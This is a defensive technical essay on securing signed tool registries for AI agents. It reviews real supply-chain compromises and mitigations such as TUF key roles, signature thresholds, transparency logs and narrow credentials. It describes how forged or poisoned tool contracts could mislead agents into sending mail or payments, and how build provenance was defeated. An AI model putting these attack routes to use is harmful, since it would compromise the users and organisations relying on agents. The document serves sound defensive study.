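Iyer and Babu have a good reply to the charge that they only moved the problem. With references, a host trusts a signed registry, in their words "a single, standard, securable artifact", instead of the metadata of every tool it uses. A company can afford hardware keys, a second reviewer and constant monitoring for one registry, but not for a thousand publishers it doesn't control.

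Suppose a company uses 1,000 tools, and each has a 1% chance of a forged contract in a given year. The expected number of forged contracts is 10, and the company is almost certain to get at least one. Now suppose it restores every contract from a single source that has a 0.1% chance of a compromise that would poison them all. The expected number falls to 1, but this is an average over 999 years with no forged contracts and one year with 1,000.

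These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate when concentration is worthwhile. If the harm is proportional to the number of forged contracts, the source only has to be safer than the average publisher. If 1,000 simultaneous failures do more harm than 1,000 separate ones, for instance because no unaffected system is left to take over, the source has to be safer by a larger factor. If the simultaneous failures are five times as harmful, the break-even probability in this example falls from 1% to 0.2%.

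The source is also riskier than the phrase "single artifact" suggests, because it includes the key, the review, the store, the delivery service, the trust root and the verifier. If each of the six had an independent 0.1% chance of a compromise that poisoned everything, the total risk would be about 0.6%, which is below 1% but above the stricter 0.2% threshold. Iyer and Babu leave key management, revocation and transparency logs out of scope, and those are much of what it takes to secure a registry in practice.

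The probability of compromise also depends on how many tools a source controls. An attacker gains more from compromising a source that controls 1,000 tools than from compromising one publisher, and will put more effort into it. Concentrating trust remains beneficial only if defenders increase their spending enough to offset that extra effort.

Central control can speed up recovery because one corrected reference can repair every host. For this to work, someone must notice the problem, and hosts must receive the correction promptly and refuse the old version. The problem is less likely to be noticed if hosts discard the publishers' own contracts, which are the easiest independent check on the source.

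A company can keep much of the benefit of signing while limiting the damage from one compromised signer. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, each organization runs its own certificate authority, with no common root above them. A compromised authority can still issue fraudulent certificates, but only within its own namespace. A company could apply this to tools by using separate signers for email, payments and files, each with no authority over the others' contracts. An attacker with the email signer's key could then expose `send_email` but not `transfer_funds`. However, the company would have several keys to protect, and it would have to notify every host consistently when it withdrew one. ATI lists consistent notification among the difficulties of decentralized trust.

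## Compromised signers and registries in practice

The closest real-world evidence on poisoned attestations comes from attacks on the systems that sign and distribute ordinary software. The incidents below involved website certificates, code packages and editor extensions, which reach users through a chain of signers, stores and automatic updates similar to the one for signed tools. None involved a signed tool contract. MCP has no standard format for one, so attackers have had few to poison.

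These attacks are also ones that somebody noticed, sometimes because the attacker made mistakes. They can show how a trusted signer fails and how people repair the damage, but not how often this happens or how long a careful attacker could go unseen.

### DigiNotar and SolarWinds

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority for websites. In the summer of 2011, an intruder took over its certificate-issuing systems and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. The intruder signed them with DigiNotar's real keys, so any browser that relied on the signature alone accepted them. Attackers used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of hundreds of thousands of people, most of them in Iran.

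The Google certificate went undetected for about seven weeks. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it didn't warn the public. The attack became public in late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of accepted keys for Google's own sites, and the false certificate didn't match it.

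DigiNotar couldn't produce a complete list of the false certificates, so revoking them one by one wasn't enough. Browser makers removed the company from their trust roots instead. This also invalidated its legitimate certificates, including those of Dutch government websites, and DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

The SolarWinds attackers tampered with Orion, the company's network-monitoring program, before it was signed, without compromising the signing key. According to SLSA, a framework for grading how securely software is built, they compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. SolarWinds then signed the finished updates as usual, and the signatures verified on every customer's machine.

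SolarWinds customers began receiving the malicious updates in March 2020. The security company FireEye exposed them in December, after investigating a break-in on its own network. By then, up to 18,000 customers had installed one. SolarWinds released clean versions, but it had signed its legitimate products with the same certificate as the malicious updates, so it had to re-sign those products with a new certificate before it could revoke the old one.

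### Stolen accounts and copied names

Many recent attackers took over an account that was allowed to publish, so they didn't need a signing key or access to a build system. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* describes how a worm called Shai-Hulud entered npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, through maintainers' compromised accounts in September 2025. The worm copied itself from package to package and stole several kinds of secrets. GitHub learned of it on 14 September.

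Snyk, a security company, counts more than 500 affected packages in the first wave, which lasted about three days. A second wave in November hit 492 packages with a combined 132 million downloads a month. A smaller wave in April 2026 was the first to use an AI coding agent's settings file to persist on infected machines.

A check on the publisher's name would have passed in the September attack because the accounts were real. Build provenance can sometimes catch this kind of attack. It is a build service's record of which source repository and build job produced a package, so a thief who uploads a package by hand with a stolen password can't produce it. A post on the blog AutoDoc, which names no author, argues that checking provenance would have exposed malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library. Legitimate Axios releases came from a verified build process, but the attacker pushed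 the malicious ones by hand with a stolen token, and they had no provenance. The check works only if the host treats missing provenance as a failure.

Publishers also leak credentials by accident. *Eclipse Foundation Revokes Leaked Open VSX Tokens Following Wiz Discovery* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the security company Wiz found publishers' access tokens exposed inside extensions on Open VSX, a public store of extensions for code editors. An attacker could have used such a token to publish or modify extensions under the owner's name. The Eclipse Foundation, which maintains Open VSX, confirmed a small number of leaks and revoked those tokens. It blamed developers' mistakes rather than a breach of its own systems, and began shortening the life of tokens so that leaked ones would expire sooner.

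Copying a publisher's name is easier than stealing its account but leaves more evidence. *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that someone uploaded 77 extensions to Open VSX between 26 July and 1 August 2026, using names and descriptions copied from real extensions. None of them did what they advertised. Most sent out little more than the name of the user's machine, while 19 collected detailed information about the machine and the project open in the editor.

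This was squatting, as the term is used for tools. The accounts had no connection to the real publishers, and the copies had low version numbers such as 0.0.1. Researchers at Manifold Security identified the copies, and Open VSX had removed all 77 by 3 August. A host that checked each extension against its expected signer would have rejected every copy on the first day.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

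An attack on TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web developers, defeated the provenance check as well, even though the project had strong publishing controls. Endor Labs notes that all TanStack maintainers used two-factor login and every release carried signed provenance. The project also used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a named build job that proves its identity with a short-lived token, so nobody has to store a long-lived token that a thief could copy.

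On 11 May 2026, an attacker nevertheless published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. Tanner Linsley, one of the maintainers, described the attack the same day in an account that traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. In outline, it went as follows:

1. The attacker proposed a code change from a copy of the project. An automatic job that measured package sizes ran the proposed code without waiting for anyone's approval.
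2. That code planted altered files in a cache of dependencies that the project's release job also used. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated and harmless change, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered files.
4. The altered files took the job's identity token and used it to publish directly to npm.

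The token was genuine, so the resulting provenance was too. SLSA (2026) confirms that the attestations were cryptographically valid and named the correct repository, build job and build service. A host that checked all three against expected values would have accepted the packages. ToolHive's strict mode runs nearly the same check on MCP servers, so a malicious server released this way would probably pass.

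Several reports, including Snyk's, stated that the packages met SLSA Build Level 3. The SLSA project corrected them, noting that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the provenance record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache and no build step can reach the signing credentials. The project argues that a Level 3 platform would have prevented this attack. That seems right for the route this attacker took, although the project is defending its own framework.

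SLSA also acknowledges that isolation has limits. A Level 3 platform faithfully builds a package from source code but doesn't check whether the source is malicious. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared build job that someone else maintains. SLSA notes that this moves the trust root rather than removing it, so whoever controls the job becomes a new point of compromise.

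The attack was short mainly because it was easy to notice. The malicious code broke the project's tests, so both release jobs failed even though packages had appeared on npm while they ran. Linsley writes that a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours longer. An outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50 UTC, roughly half an hour after the first one appeared. (The summary of Linsley's account gives 20 minutes, but his timeline doesn't support that.) TanStack had no alerts of its own. According to SLSA, a simple alarm for packages published by a failed job would have caught the attack within minutes.

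Withdrawing the packages took longer than finding them. TanStack's own release job had signed them, so there was no stolen long-lived key to revoke. The maintainers emptied the caches and repaired the job that had run the attacker's code. But npm doesn't let a publisher delete a package that other packages depend on, so for nearly all of the 42 they could only attach a warning and ask npm to remove the files. Linsley estimates that this left the packages installable for hours longer.

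By then the malware was spreading through other publishers' packages. SLSA puts the total at more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. Grafana Labs, which was compromised through the TanStack packages, was still dealing with the consequences in June, when the security firm Mandiant began examining its logs. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

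Critics quoted by InfoQ (2026) blame trusted publishing, because a compromised job can obtain credentials for every package tied to its repository. Linsley complains that nobody reviews individual releases once a project has set up trusted publishing. Five months earlier, GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) had announced plans for "staged publishing", which would hold a package until an owner approved it with a second login factor. This would have stopped the TanStack releases if it had applied to build jobs and the owners had noticed that they hadn't requested 84 new versions.

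### MCP packages, Trivy and LiteLLM

Three other attacks from this period were more closely related to AI agents, but the available accounts are much less detailed. Help Net Security reports that in June 2026 a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and tried to steal keys for AI coding assistants. The report doesn't cover how many packages were involved, how the attackers got publishing rights or how long the packages stayed up.

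Wiz tracked a group called TeamPCP that attacked Trivy and LiteLLM, according to the consultancy Thoughtworks. Trivy scans software for security problems, and LiteLLM is a gateway through which programs reach language models. In each case, someone exploited stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems. Thoughtworks doesn't say whether the malicious releases carried valid signatures, so it is unclear whether a signed registry would have approved them.

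A compromised scanner or gateway could undermine the protection a tool registry provides. A registry's reviewers may use a scanner like Trivy to decide what to sign. An attacker who controlled that scanner could make it pass a malicious tool, and might also gain access to the reviewers' credentials. Even after the host has checked every tool definition, a compromised gateway could alter the text the model receives.

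### The Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

The most recent case directly involves an AI agent, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which an extension makes available inside code editors. On 29 October 2026, the Cursor editor's marketplace offered a modified version of this extension under Anthropic's name. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports Cursor's account that the modified extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, or about 11 hours, and affected at most 5,000 users.

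Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Phorion found malicious code at the start of an otherwise normal extension. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user or the agent did anything. It tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the machine, and it sent out the names, but not the values, of settings that seemed to hold passwords or access keys. Programming errors and missing administrator rights blocked the remote access on many machines.

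It is still unclear how the extension got into the marketplace. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* notes that Cursor hasn't explained how the attackers distributed it under the Claude Code name. Phorion said it had found the package on Open VSX, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that the Open VSX version was compromised and says the attack took place in Cursor's own marketplace. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) lists two malicious versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. It adds that Microsoft, which analysed the code, confirmed with Anthropic that Anthropic's systems were not breached. Microsoft also knew of no malicious copy on its own marketplace or on npm.

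This suggests that the attacker compromised the marketplace or an account with publishing rights there, not Anthropic's own release process. None of these four reports covers whether the extension was signed or the editor checked for a signature. Sharma told Help Net Security that checking the publisher's name doesn't help when the publisher is real. A signature from a key that only Anthropic held could have helped, because an attacker who controlled the listing couldn't have produced it.

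Cursor's response was unusually thorough. It removed the malicious version, shut the whole marketplace, looked for other altered extensions and found none. It then replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. The hosting company took the attacker's server offline. But the extension had installed separate scripts that kept running after users uninstalled it, so Cursor advised affected users to isolate their machines, consider rebuilding them and replace every credential the machines could reach.

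### Would a signed registry have helped?

The answer depends on what the registry's signature certifies. Under a simple policy, the host accepts any release signed by the expected publisher. Under a stricter one, the host's own organization reviews each release and signs its exact hash, and the host accepts only those releases. The table applies both policies to the cases documented in enough detail to judge. For DigiNotar, the "release" is a website's certificate.

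| Incident | Expected publisher's signature | Organization's own signature on each release |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Approved, if DigiNotar was trusted to vouch for any site | Stopped, if reviewers had recorded Google's real key |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Approved | Delayed, then probably approved |
| First npm worm, 2025 | Approved if a publishing account was enough to sign, stopped if signing needed a separate key | Delayed, probably until discovery |
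| 77 copied extensions, 2026 | Stopped | Stopped |
| TanStack, 2026 | Approved | Delayed until discovery |
| Claude Code extension, 2026 | Stopped if only Anthropic could sign, possibly approved if the marketplace signed | Delayed until discovery |

A publisher's signature works well against impostors but gives no protection once an attacker controls the publisher's release process. TanStack is the clearest example because it had already adopted the measures people usually recommend after an account theft.

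Most of the benefit in the last column comes from waiting, as in Valadon's advice to hold back new package versions. If reviewers had held every release for a day, outsiders would have exposed the TanStack packages and the Claude Code extension before anyone approved them. This would work even if many organizations waited, as long as researchers kept examining new releases, as the person who reported TanStack did. Waiting would not have helped against SolarWinds, whose customers ran the malicious updates for months. Reviewers would have had to find the hidden code themselves, in a product that otherwise worked normally.

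The signature would also have to cover the code. None of the package or extension attacks depended on changing a tool's description, parameters or declared effects, and the Claude Code extension did its damage before the agent called any tool. A reference contract limited to those fields would still have matched the tool throughout these attacks, and it could have matched in the MCPoison attack too.

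Attackers can adapt to waiting periods too. The code hidden in SolarWinds' updates could stay inactive for up to two weeks after installation, longer than most organizations would want to hold back an update. If hosts routinely waited a day before accepting new tools, attackers would have good reason to use the same kind of delay.

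## Limiting the damage and restoring trust

Delaying new releases helps only if someone discovers the attack in time, so a registry also has to plan for a compromised key. In August 2008, an intruder broke into a server that signed software for the Linux distribution Fedora, and around the same time someone broke into one of Red Hat's signing systems. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes both cases. Fedora sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one, but anyone who had stolen the old key could have done the same. Red Hat kept its key in custom hardware and believes the key never left it. The intruder still got the system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, and Red Hat had no secure way to make users' machines reject them.

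Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) so that an update system could survive the loss of some of its keys. TUF can distribute any kind of file, including reference contracts. Morphir, an open-source project, applies it to a repository of developer tools.

### A separate key for each job

TUF divides the signing among four roles. In a tool registry, they could work as follows:

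| Role | What it signs | Where to keep the keys | What an attacker with only these keys can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles | Offline, with several holders | Replace every other key and sign anything |
| Targets | The hashes of the reference contracts | Offline | Nothing without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The current version of each list of contracts | Offline if possible | Nothing without the timestamp key |
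| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the newest | Online, for automatic signing | Hide updates for a limited time |

An attacker with both the snapshot and timestamp keys can combine lists of contracts that were never current together, but also needs the targets keys to deliver a forged contract. This protection is weaker if the registry signs snapshots and timestamps automatically, because an attacker with the targets keys and permission to upload files could then publish a forged list and let the registry's software add the other signatures. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that automation can leave the targets role with almost full control over content.

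The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. A registry could let Acme's key sign only contracts under `example.acme/`, or give email and payment tools different signers. Metere's ATSA doesn't limit keys this way. To end a delegation, the registry signs a new list without it. In a prototype for PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role. The file listing the current versions grew to about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, and changed with every release. A company with 1,000 tools would have a much smaller file.

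Every host needs an authentic copy of the first root file. Morphir includes it in its command-line program, and an administrator can install a different one. To change the root keys later, the registry signs the next root file with the required number of old keys and the required number of new ones. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, the version 2 file needs two signatures from version 1's keys and three from its own. A host that has been off for a year fetches each version it missed and checks it against the one before, so administrators don't have to update each machine by hand. Petrov (2026) describes using TUF for this reason to distribute the trust root of a private Sigstore installation.

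TUF does not detect a poisoned review. Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal processes are secure, so if reviewers approve a forged contract, every role will sign it correctly.

### How much a threshold helps

A threshold rule requires signatures from at least *t* of *n* keys. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any one key in a given year, and the thefts are independent. Under a two-of-three rule, the attacker can succeed by stealing exactly two keys, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

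3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The risk falls from 5% to 0.725%. The table compares other rules and shows how many keys the holders can lose and still sign.

| Rule | Chance that an attacker can sign | Keys the holders can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 0 |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 0 |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 1 |
| Three of five | 0.116% | 2 |

Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds mainly for the root and targets roles, and think a two-of-two threshold gives a small project some protection. Sigstore uses a three-of-five threshold for its own root.

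These figures assume that each key is stolen independently. Suppose instead that all three keys are in the same cloud account, and that four of each key's five percentage points of risk come from a break-in to that account, which would expose all three. The chance of defeating the two-of-three rule is then about 4.03%, of which separate thefts contribute only 0.03 points. Most of the rule's benefit is lost, even though the registry still checks two signatures. Samuel and colleagues give the same warning about small organizations, where keys stored together offer only the security of one.

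A shared reviewer can remove even more of the benefit. If three people sign whatever one colleague approves, and that colleague has a 5% chance of approving a poisoned contract, the threshold leaves the 5% unchanged. Key theft raises the total risk to about 5.7%. The threshold would lower the 5% only if each signer examined the contract separately.

Keys that depend on the same equipment can also fail together. Sigstore's five keyholders all use YubiKeys, a brand of hardware key, so a serious flaw in that product could affect every key. Samuel and colleagues advise using different types of keys and different software to generate them.

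Software that miscounts signatures can defeat a threshold without any of this. CraftedSignal (2026) describes a flaw in tough, a TUF library, that let an attacker with one valid key meet a threshold meant to require several. According to ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-23992*, some versions of another library, go-tuf, accepted a threshold of zero, which turned off signature verification. A host should therefore reject thresholds below one and count each key only once.

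### What a transparency log proves

Forged contracts are most useful to an attacker if nobody sees them. A registry can make secret forgery harder by adding every contract to a public append-only log and having hosts reject any contract that isn't in it. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* shows how to build such a log for a service that supplies encryption keys, and the same design works for tool contracts.

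The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until only one hash remains. For four contracts, A to D:

*h*(AB) = H(*h*(A), *h*(B))

*h*(CD) = H(*h*(C), *h*(D))

top hash = H(*h*(AB), *h*(CD))

The log signs the top hash and the number of entries. This signed summary is called a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that a contract is in the log. For contract C, the registry sends the host *h*(D) and *h*(AB). The host computes *h*(C) from the contract it received, combines that with *h*(D), and combines the result with *h*(AB). If the final hash matches the top hash in the checkpoint, C is in the log. The host doesn't need to download the other contracts, and the proof for a log of a million entries contains only about 20 hashes.

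A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. If someone adds contracts E to H, the new top hash is H(old top hash, *h*(EFGH)). The log supplies *h*(EFGH), and anyone who kept the old top hash can recompute the new one. If the log had altered or removed an earlier contract, the result would not match the new top hash it published.

Neither proof shows that a contract is true, so monitors have to look for false ones by reading the new entries. Acme's monitor would look for contracts for `query_orders` that Acme never signed. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on rekor-monitor, which alerts package maintainers when someone uses their identity to sign. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that a monitor must download every entry, because it couldn't tell whether results from the log's search function were complete.

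Different people can check different claims in a tool contract. Only Acme knows whether it authorized a signature, but anyone can check that the log doesn't contain two different contracts with the same tool name and version. Anyone with the source code and build instructions may be able to check the code digest. Only a knowledgeable reviewer can check a risk label, so a false one could remain in a public log for months.

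### Witnesses and split views

A dishonest log operator could show hosts a list with the forged `send_email` contract and show Acme's monitor a list without it, which is called a split view. Each list would produce valid proofs.

Witnesses are outside parties that make a split view harder to create. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it saw from a log and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof. Hosts and monitors accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

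Hosts and monitors also need to have witnesses in common. A post on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, points out that if their witnesses are entirely separate, the log can show hosts one list and monitors another. In Valsorda's example, hosts require signatures from any three of ten witness operators. Monitors then need signatures from at least eight, because any eight of the ten must include at least one of the three a host relied on.

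Valsorda's service requires signatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, Mullvad and Geomys. Geomys, his organization, also runs the log. A dishonest operator in that position could show one list to TrustFabric and another to Mullvad, then sign both with its own witness, giving each list the required two signatures. Monitors could prevent this by requiring all three signatures, and a registry can avoid the problem by choosing only witnesses it doesn't run.

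Even with honest witnesses, a log exposes a forged contract without preventing its use. Suppose an attacker adds the contract at 9:00, a host verifies its inclusion at 9:05, and Acme's monitor raises an alarm at 10:00. The agent may have already sent the email at 9:06. A host could accept only contracts that have been in the log for a day, but this would also delay legitimate corrections.

Valsorda notes that an inclusion proof also doesn't show whether a contract is the latest version. TUF's snapshot and timestamp files provide that information, so a registry would benefit from using TUF alongside a transparency log.

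### How long a forged contract stays in use

Once someone finds a forged contract, hosts have to stop using it. The longest exposure is roughly:

exposure window = detection time + revocation time + longest cache lifetime

If a monitor finds the forgery after 6 hours, the registry takes 2 hours to confirm it and publish a correction, and hosts cache contracts for up to 24 hours, the forgery can remain in use for up to 6 + 2 + 24 = 32 hours. Shortening the cache to one hour reduces the maximum to 9 hours.

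Shortening the cache lifetime helps much less when detection is slow. The table uses detection times from earlier incidents and keeps the revocation time at two hours.

| Detection time | With a 24-hour cache | With a one-hour cache |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour, as with TanStack | 26.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Six hours, as in the example | 32 hours | 9 hours |
| Seven weeks, as with DigiNotar's false Google certificate | 1,202 hours | 1,179 hours |

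The formula assumes that hosts can receive the correction. In a freeze attack, an attacker who controls a host's connection withholds the correction and keeps sending the old files. Samuel and colleagues therefore distinguish explicit revocation, in which a message tells hosts to stop trusting something, from implicit revocation, in which trust ends automatically at a set time. If hosts check for updates every hour but accept each timestamp file for 24 hours, most would be exposed for no more than 9 hours, but a host whose updates the attacker blocks could be exposed for 32.

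An attacker who steals the timestamp key can extend the freeze by signing new timestamp files, but only until one of the other roles' files expires. Setting back a host's clock can also make expired files look current, so the host needs a reliable source of time.

Short expiry times make agents more dependent on the registry staying online. If timestamp files last one hour and the registry is down for five, hosts that refuse expired data lose their tools for at least four hours. An attacker could cause this by overloading the registry. With a 24-hour limit, a host that had checked the registry within the hour before the outage would keep its tools.

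TUF stops an update when the relevant files have expired, but the application decides what to do next. A host could block tools that send emails or payments after an hour without fresh data, and let read-only tools continue for a day. It should use its own list to decide which tools belong in each group, not the risk labels in the contracts.

Mirrors, which are extra copies of the registry on other servers, reduce the risk of an outage. They can't sign anything, so adding one gives no new party authority over the contracts. However, mirrors must fetch new timestamp files before the old ones expire. Samuel and colleagues calculate that if mirrors update once a day, timestamp files must stay valid for at least one to two days. A one-hour limit would require mirrors to update several times an hour.

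### Independent attesters and repeated builds

Thresholds and logs protect the signing process, but the contract and the code also need independent checks. Jamshidi and colleagues say their framework would need extra measures against insiders and compromised verifiers, including distributed verification and third-party monitoring.

in-toto is an open framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. The project's owner signs a list of the required steps and the key for each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of its inputs and outputs. For `query_orders`, the build service could record the source code it received and the program it produced. A reviewer could then record that program's hash and the hash of the contract. A verifier checks that each step started with the previous step's output.

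This chain reveals whether an attacker replaced the program between the build and the review, but not changes an attacker made inside the build service, because the service signs the altered program as its own output. This is why the malicious TanStack packages had valid SLSA provenance.

Reproducible builds can expose an altered build. A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always produce an identical file, so someone else can repeat it on a separate machine and compare hashes. Transparency.dev gives the example of USB Armory, a small security computer whose firmware log records what others need to do this: the source version, the build tools and the hash of the result. If the SolarWinds and TanStack builds had been reproducible, an independent rebuild would probably have exposed the altered releases, because the attackers changed the output without changing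 the project's source code. A rebuild would not have caught malicious code in the source.

Repeated builds also require fixed dependencies. Corelight's server doesn't have them, so two people could build the same release correctly and get different results. Even matching builds don't show what a remote operator is running.

To check the claims in a contract, a second organization could write its own contract for `query_orders` from the tool's code and observed behaviour, and the host could refuse the tool if the two contracts differed on effects, risk or authorization. This works only if the two organizations don't make the same mistakes, a condition that Okafor and colleagues also set for identity providers.

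Reviewers can easily lose their independence. Two reviewers may rely on the same vulnerability scanner or publisher documentation, or use the same language model to draft their contracts. Babu and Iyer found that model-drafted contracts often contain wrong risk labels. Two reviewers who accepted the same model's draft would probably repeat many of its errors, and their matching contracts would look like confirmation.

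### Limits that hold when the contract lies

Suppose all these measures fail, and every host has a reference contract that falsely describes `send_email` as a low-risk way to produce a summary. Other controls can still prevent harm if they don't take their settings from the contract. If a host used the contract's `permissions` field to configure the tool's sandbox, for example, the attacker could widen the sandbox by forging that field.

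| Control | Who enforces it | Effect on the forged `send_email` | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The operating system or container | A local tool can reach only the company's mail server | Harmful messages sent through that server |
| Narrow credential | The mail service | An agent with read-only access can't send anything | Misuse of the access it does have |
| Sending or spending limit | The mail or payment service | The tool can send only a few messages | Damage below the limit |
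| Confirmation | Host code, from the company's own list of actions | The user sees the recipient and text before sending | Requests the user approves without reading |

Samuel and colleagues use browser extensions to show why sandboxes are useful. If an extension has few privileges, a malicious update can't take over the rest of the computer. If it also can't interfere with the updater, a later update can remove the malicious code. The altered Claude Code extension left scripts behind, so a clean update was not enough for some users.

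A sandbox on the host can't contain a tool that runs on someone else's server. Narrow credentials are more useful there, because the service that performs the action enforces them. An agent summarizing mail needs a credential that can read mail but not send it. The host should choose this credential based on the user's request. If it used the path chosen by the gate instead, the forged contract would put `send_email` on that path and the host would grant permission to send.

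Limits at the service also reduce the harm during the exposure window. If a payment account allows at most $500 in any 24-hour period, an attacker could take up to $1,000 in a 32-hour window and up to $500 in a 9-hour window. The limit works even if every contract, signature and log entry is false, but it blocks larger legitimate payments too.

Confirmation works only if the host recognizes irreversible actions from the request itself, not from the tool's name or risk label. For example, it should treat any request to the mail service's sending function as irreversible. The host should show the user the final recipient and content, because an earlier summary may not match what the tool will send. Showing only a file name is not enough, as Sambrook and Sovio's substituted contract showed.

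These controls all leave some room for misuse. Restricting destinations didn't stop Aun and colleagues' text-extraction tool, so a host should also limit which data a tool can see. For an email agent, that would mean giving the tool one message instead of the whole mailbox.

### Recovering from a root compromise

If an attacker steals fewer root keys than the threshold requires, the attacker can't sign a root file that hosts would accept, and the remaining holders can replace the stolen keys with an ordinary rotation.

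If the attacker has enough keys to meet the threshold, both sides can sign a valid new root file, and hosts can't tell which to accept. The TUF specification therefore recommends replacing the root keys out of band, meaning by a route that doesn't depend on the old keys. It also warns that the safest assumption is that the attacker has installed malware on affected machines. TUF gives no full recovery procedure for tool registries, but its rules and the earlier incidents suggest this order:

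1. Stop irreversible actions. Cancel the agents' credentials at the mail, payment and file services, which don't depend on the registry, and stop hosts from accepting registry updates.
2. Save the evidence. Copy the logs, root files and reference contracts from the registry and from affected hosts before anyone cleans them.
3. Find out how the attacker got the keys, and close that route. Otherwise, the attacker may steal the new keys too.
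4. Create new keys for every role on clean machines. Choose holders and storage that don't share the weakness the attacker used.
5. Rebuild the reference contracts. Use backups and the transparency log to identify those from before the break-in, and review everything later again. Begin with tools that send, pay or delete.
6. Rebuild any host that ran a suspect tool. Malware on the host could replace the new root file as soon as it arrived.
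7. Deliver the new root file by a separate route, such as a company's device-management system, and have administrators confirm its hash by phone. Remove the old keys from every host.
8. Clear the version numbers that hosts remember. If the attacker signed inflated ones, hosts would reject genuine updates.
9. Restore tools in stages, beginning with those that only read data. Issue new credentials as each tool returns.

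TUF already includes part of the eighth step. When a new root file changes the timestamp or snapshot keys, the client deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot files, including the inflated version numbers in them. A host that also stores the highest version of each tool contract, as the earlier checking procedure recommends, has to clear that record separately.

The fifth step is likely to take the longest. If the registry signed its existing contracts with new keys without checking them, it would also re-sign the attacker's forgeries. Like DigiNotar, the registry may be unable to list everything the attacker signed. A witnessed log improves its chances of compiling that list, provided the registry's hosts accepted only logged contracts and the attacker did not also control the witnesses.

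Issuing new keys doesn't reverse what the agents have already done. Someone has to check the emails, payments and shared files from the entire exposure window, which starts when the first forged contract appeared, not when the monitor raised the alarm.
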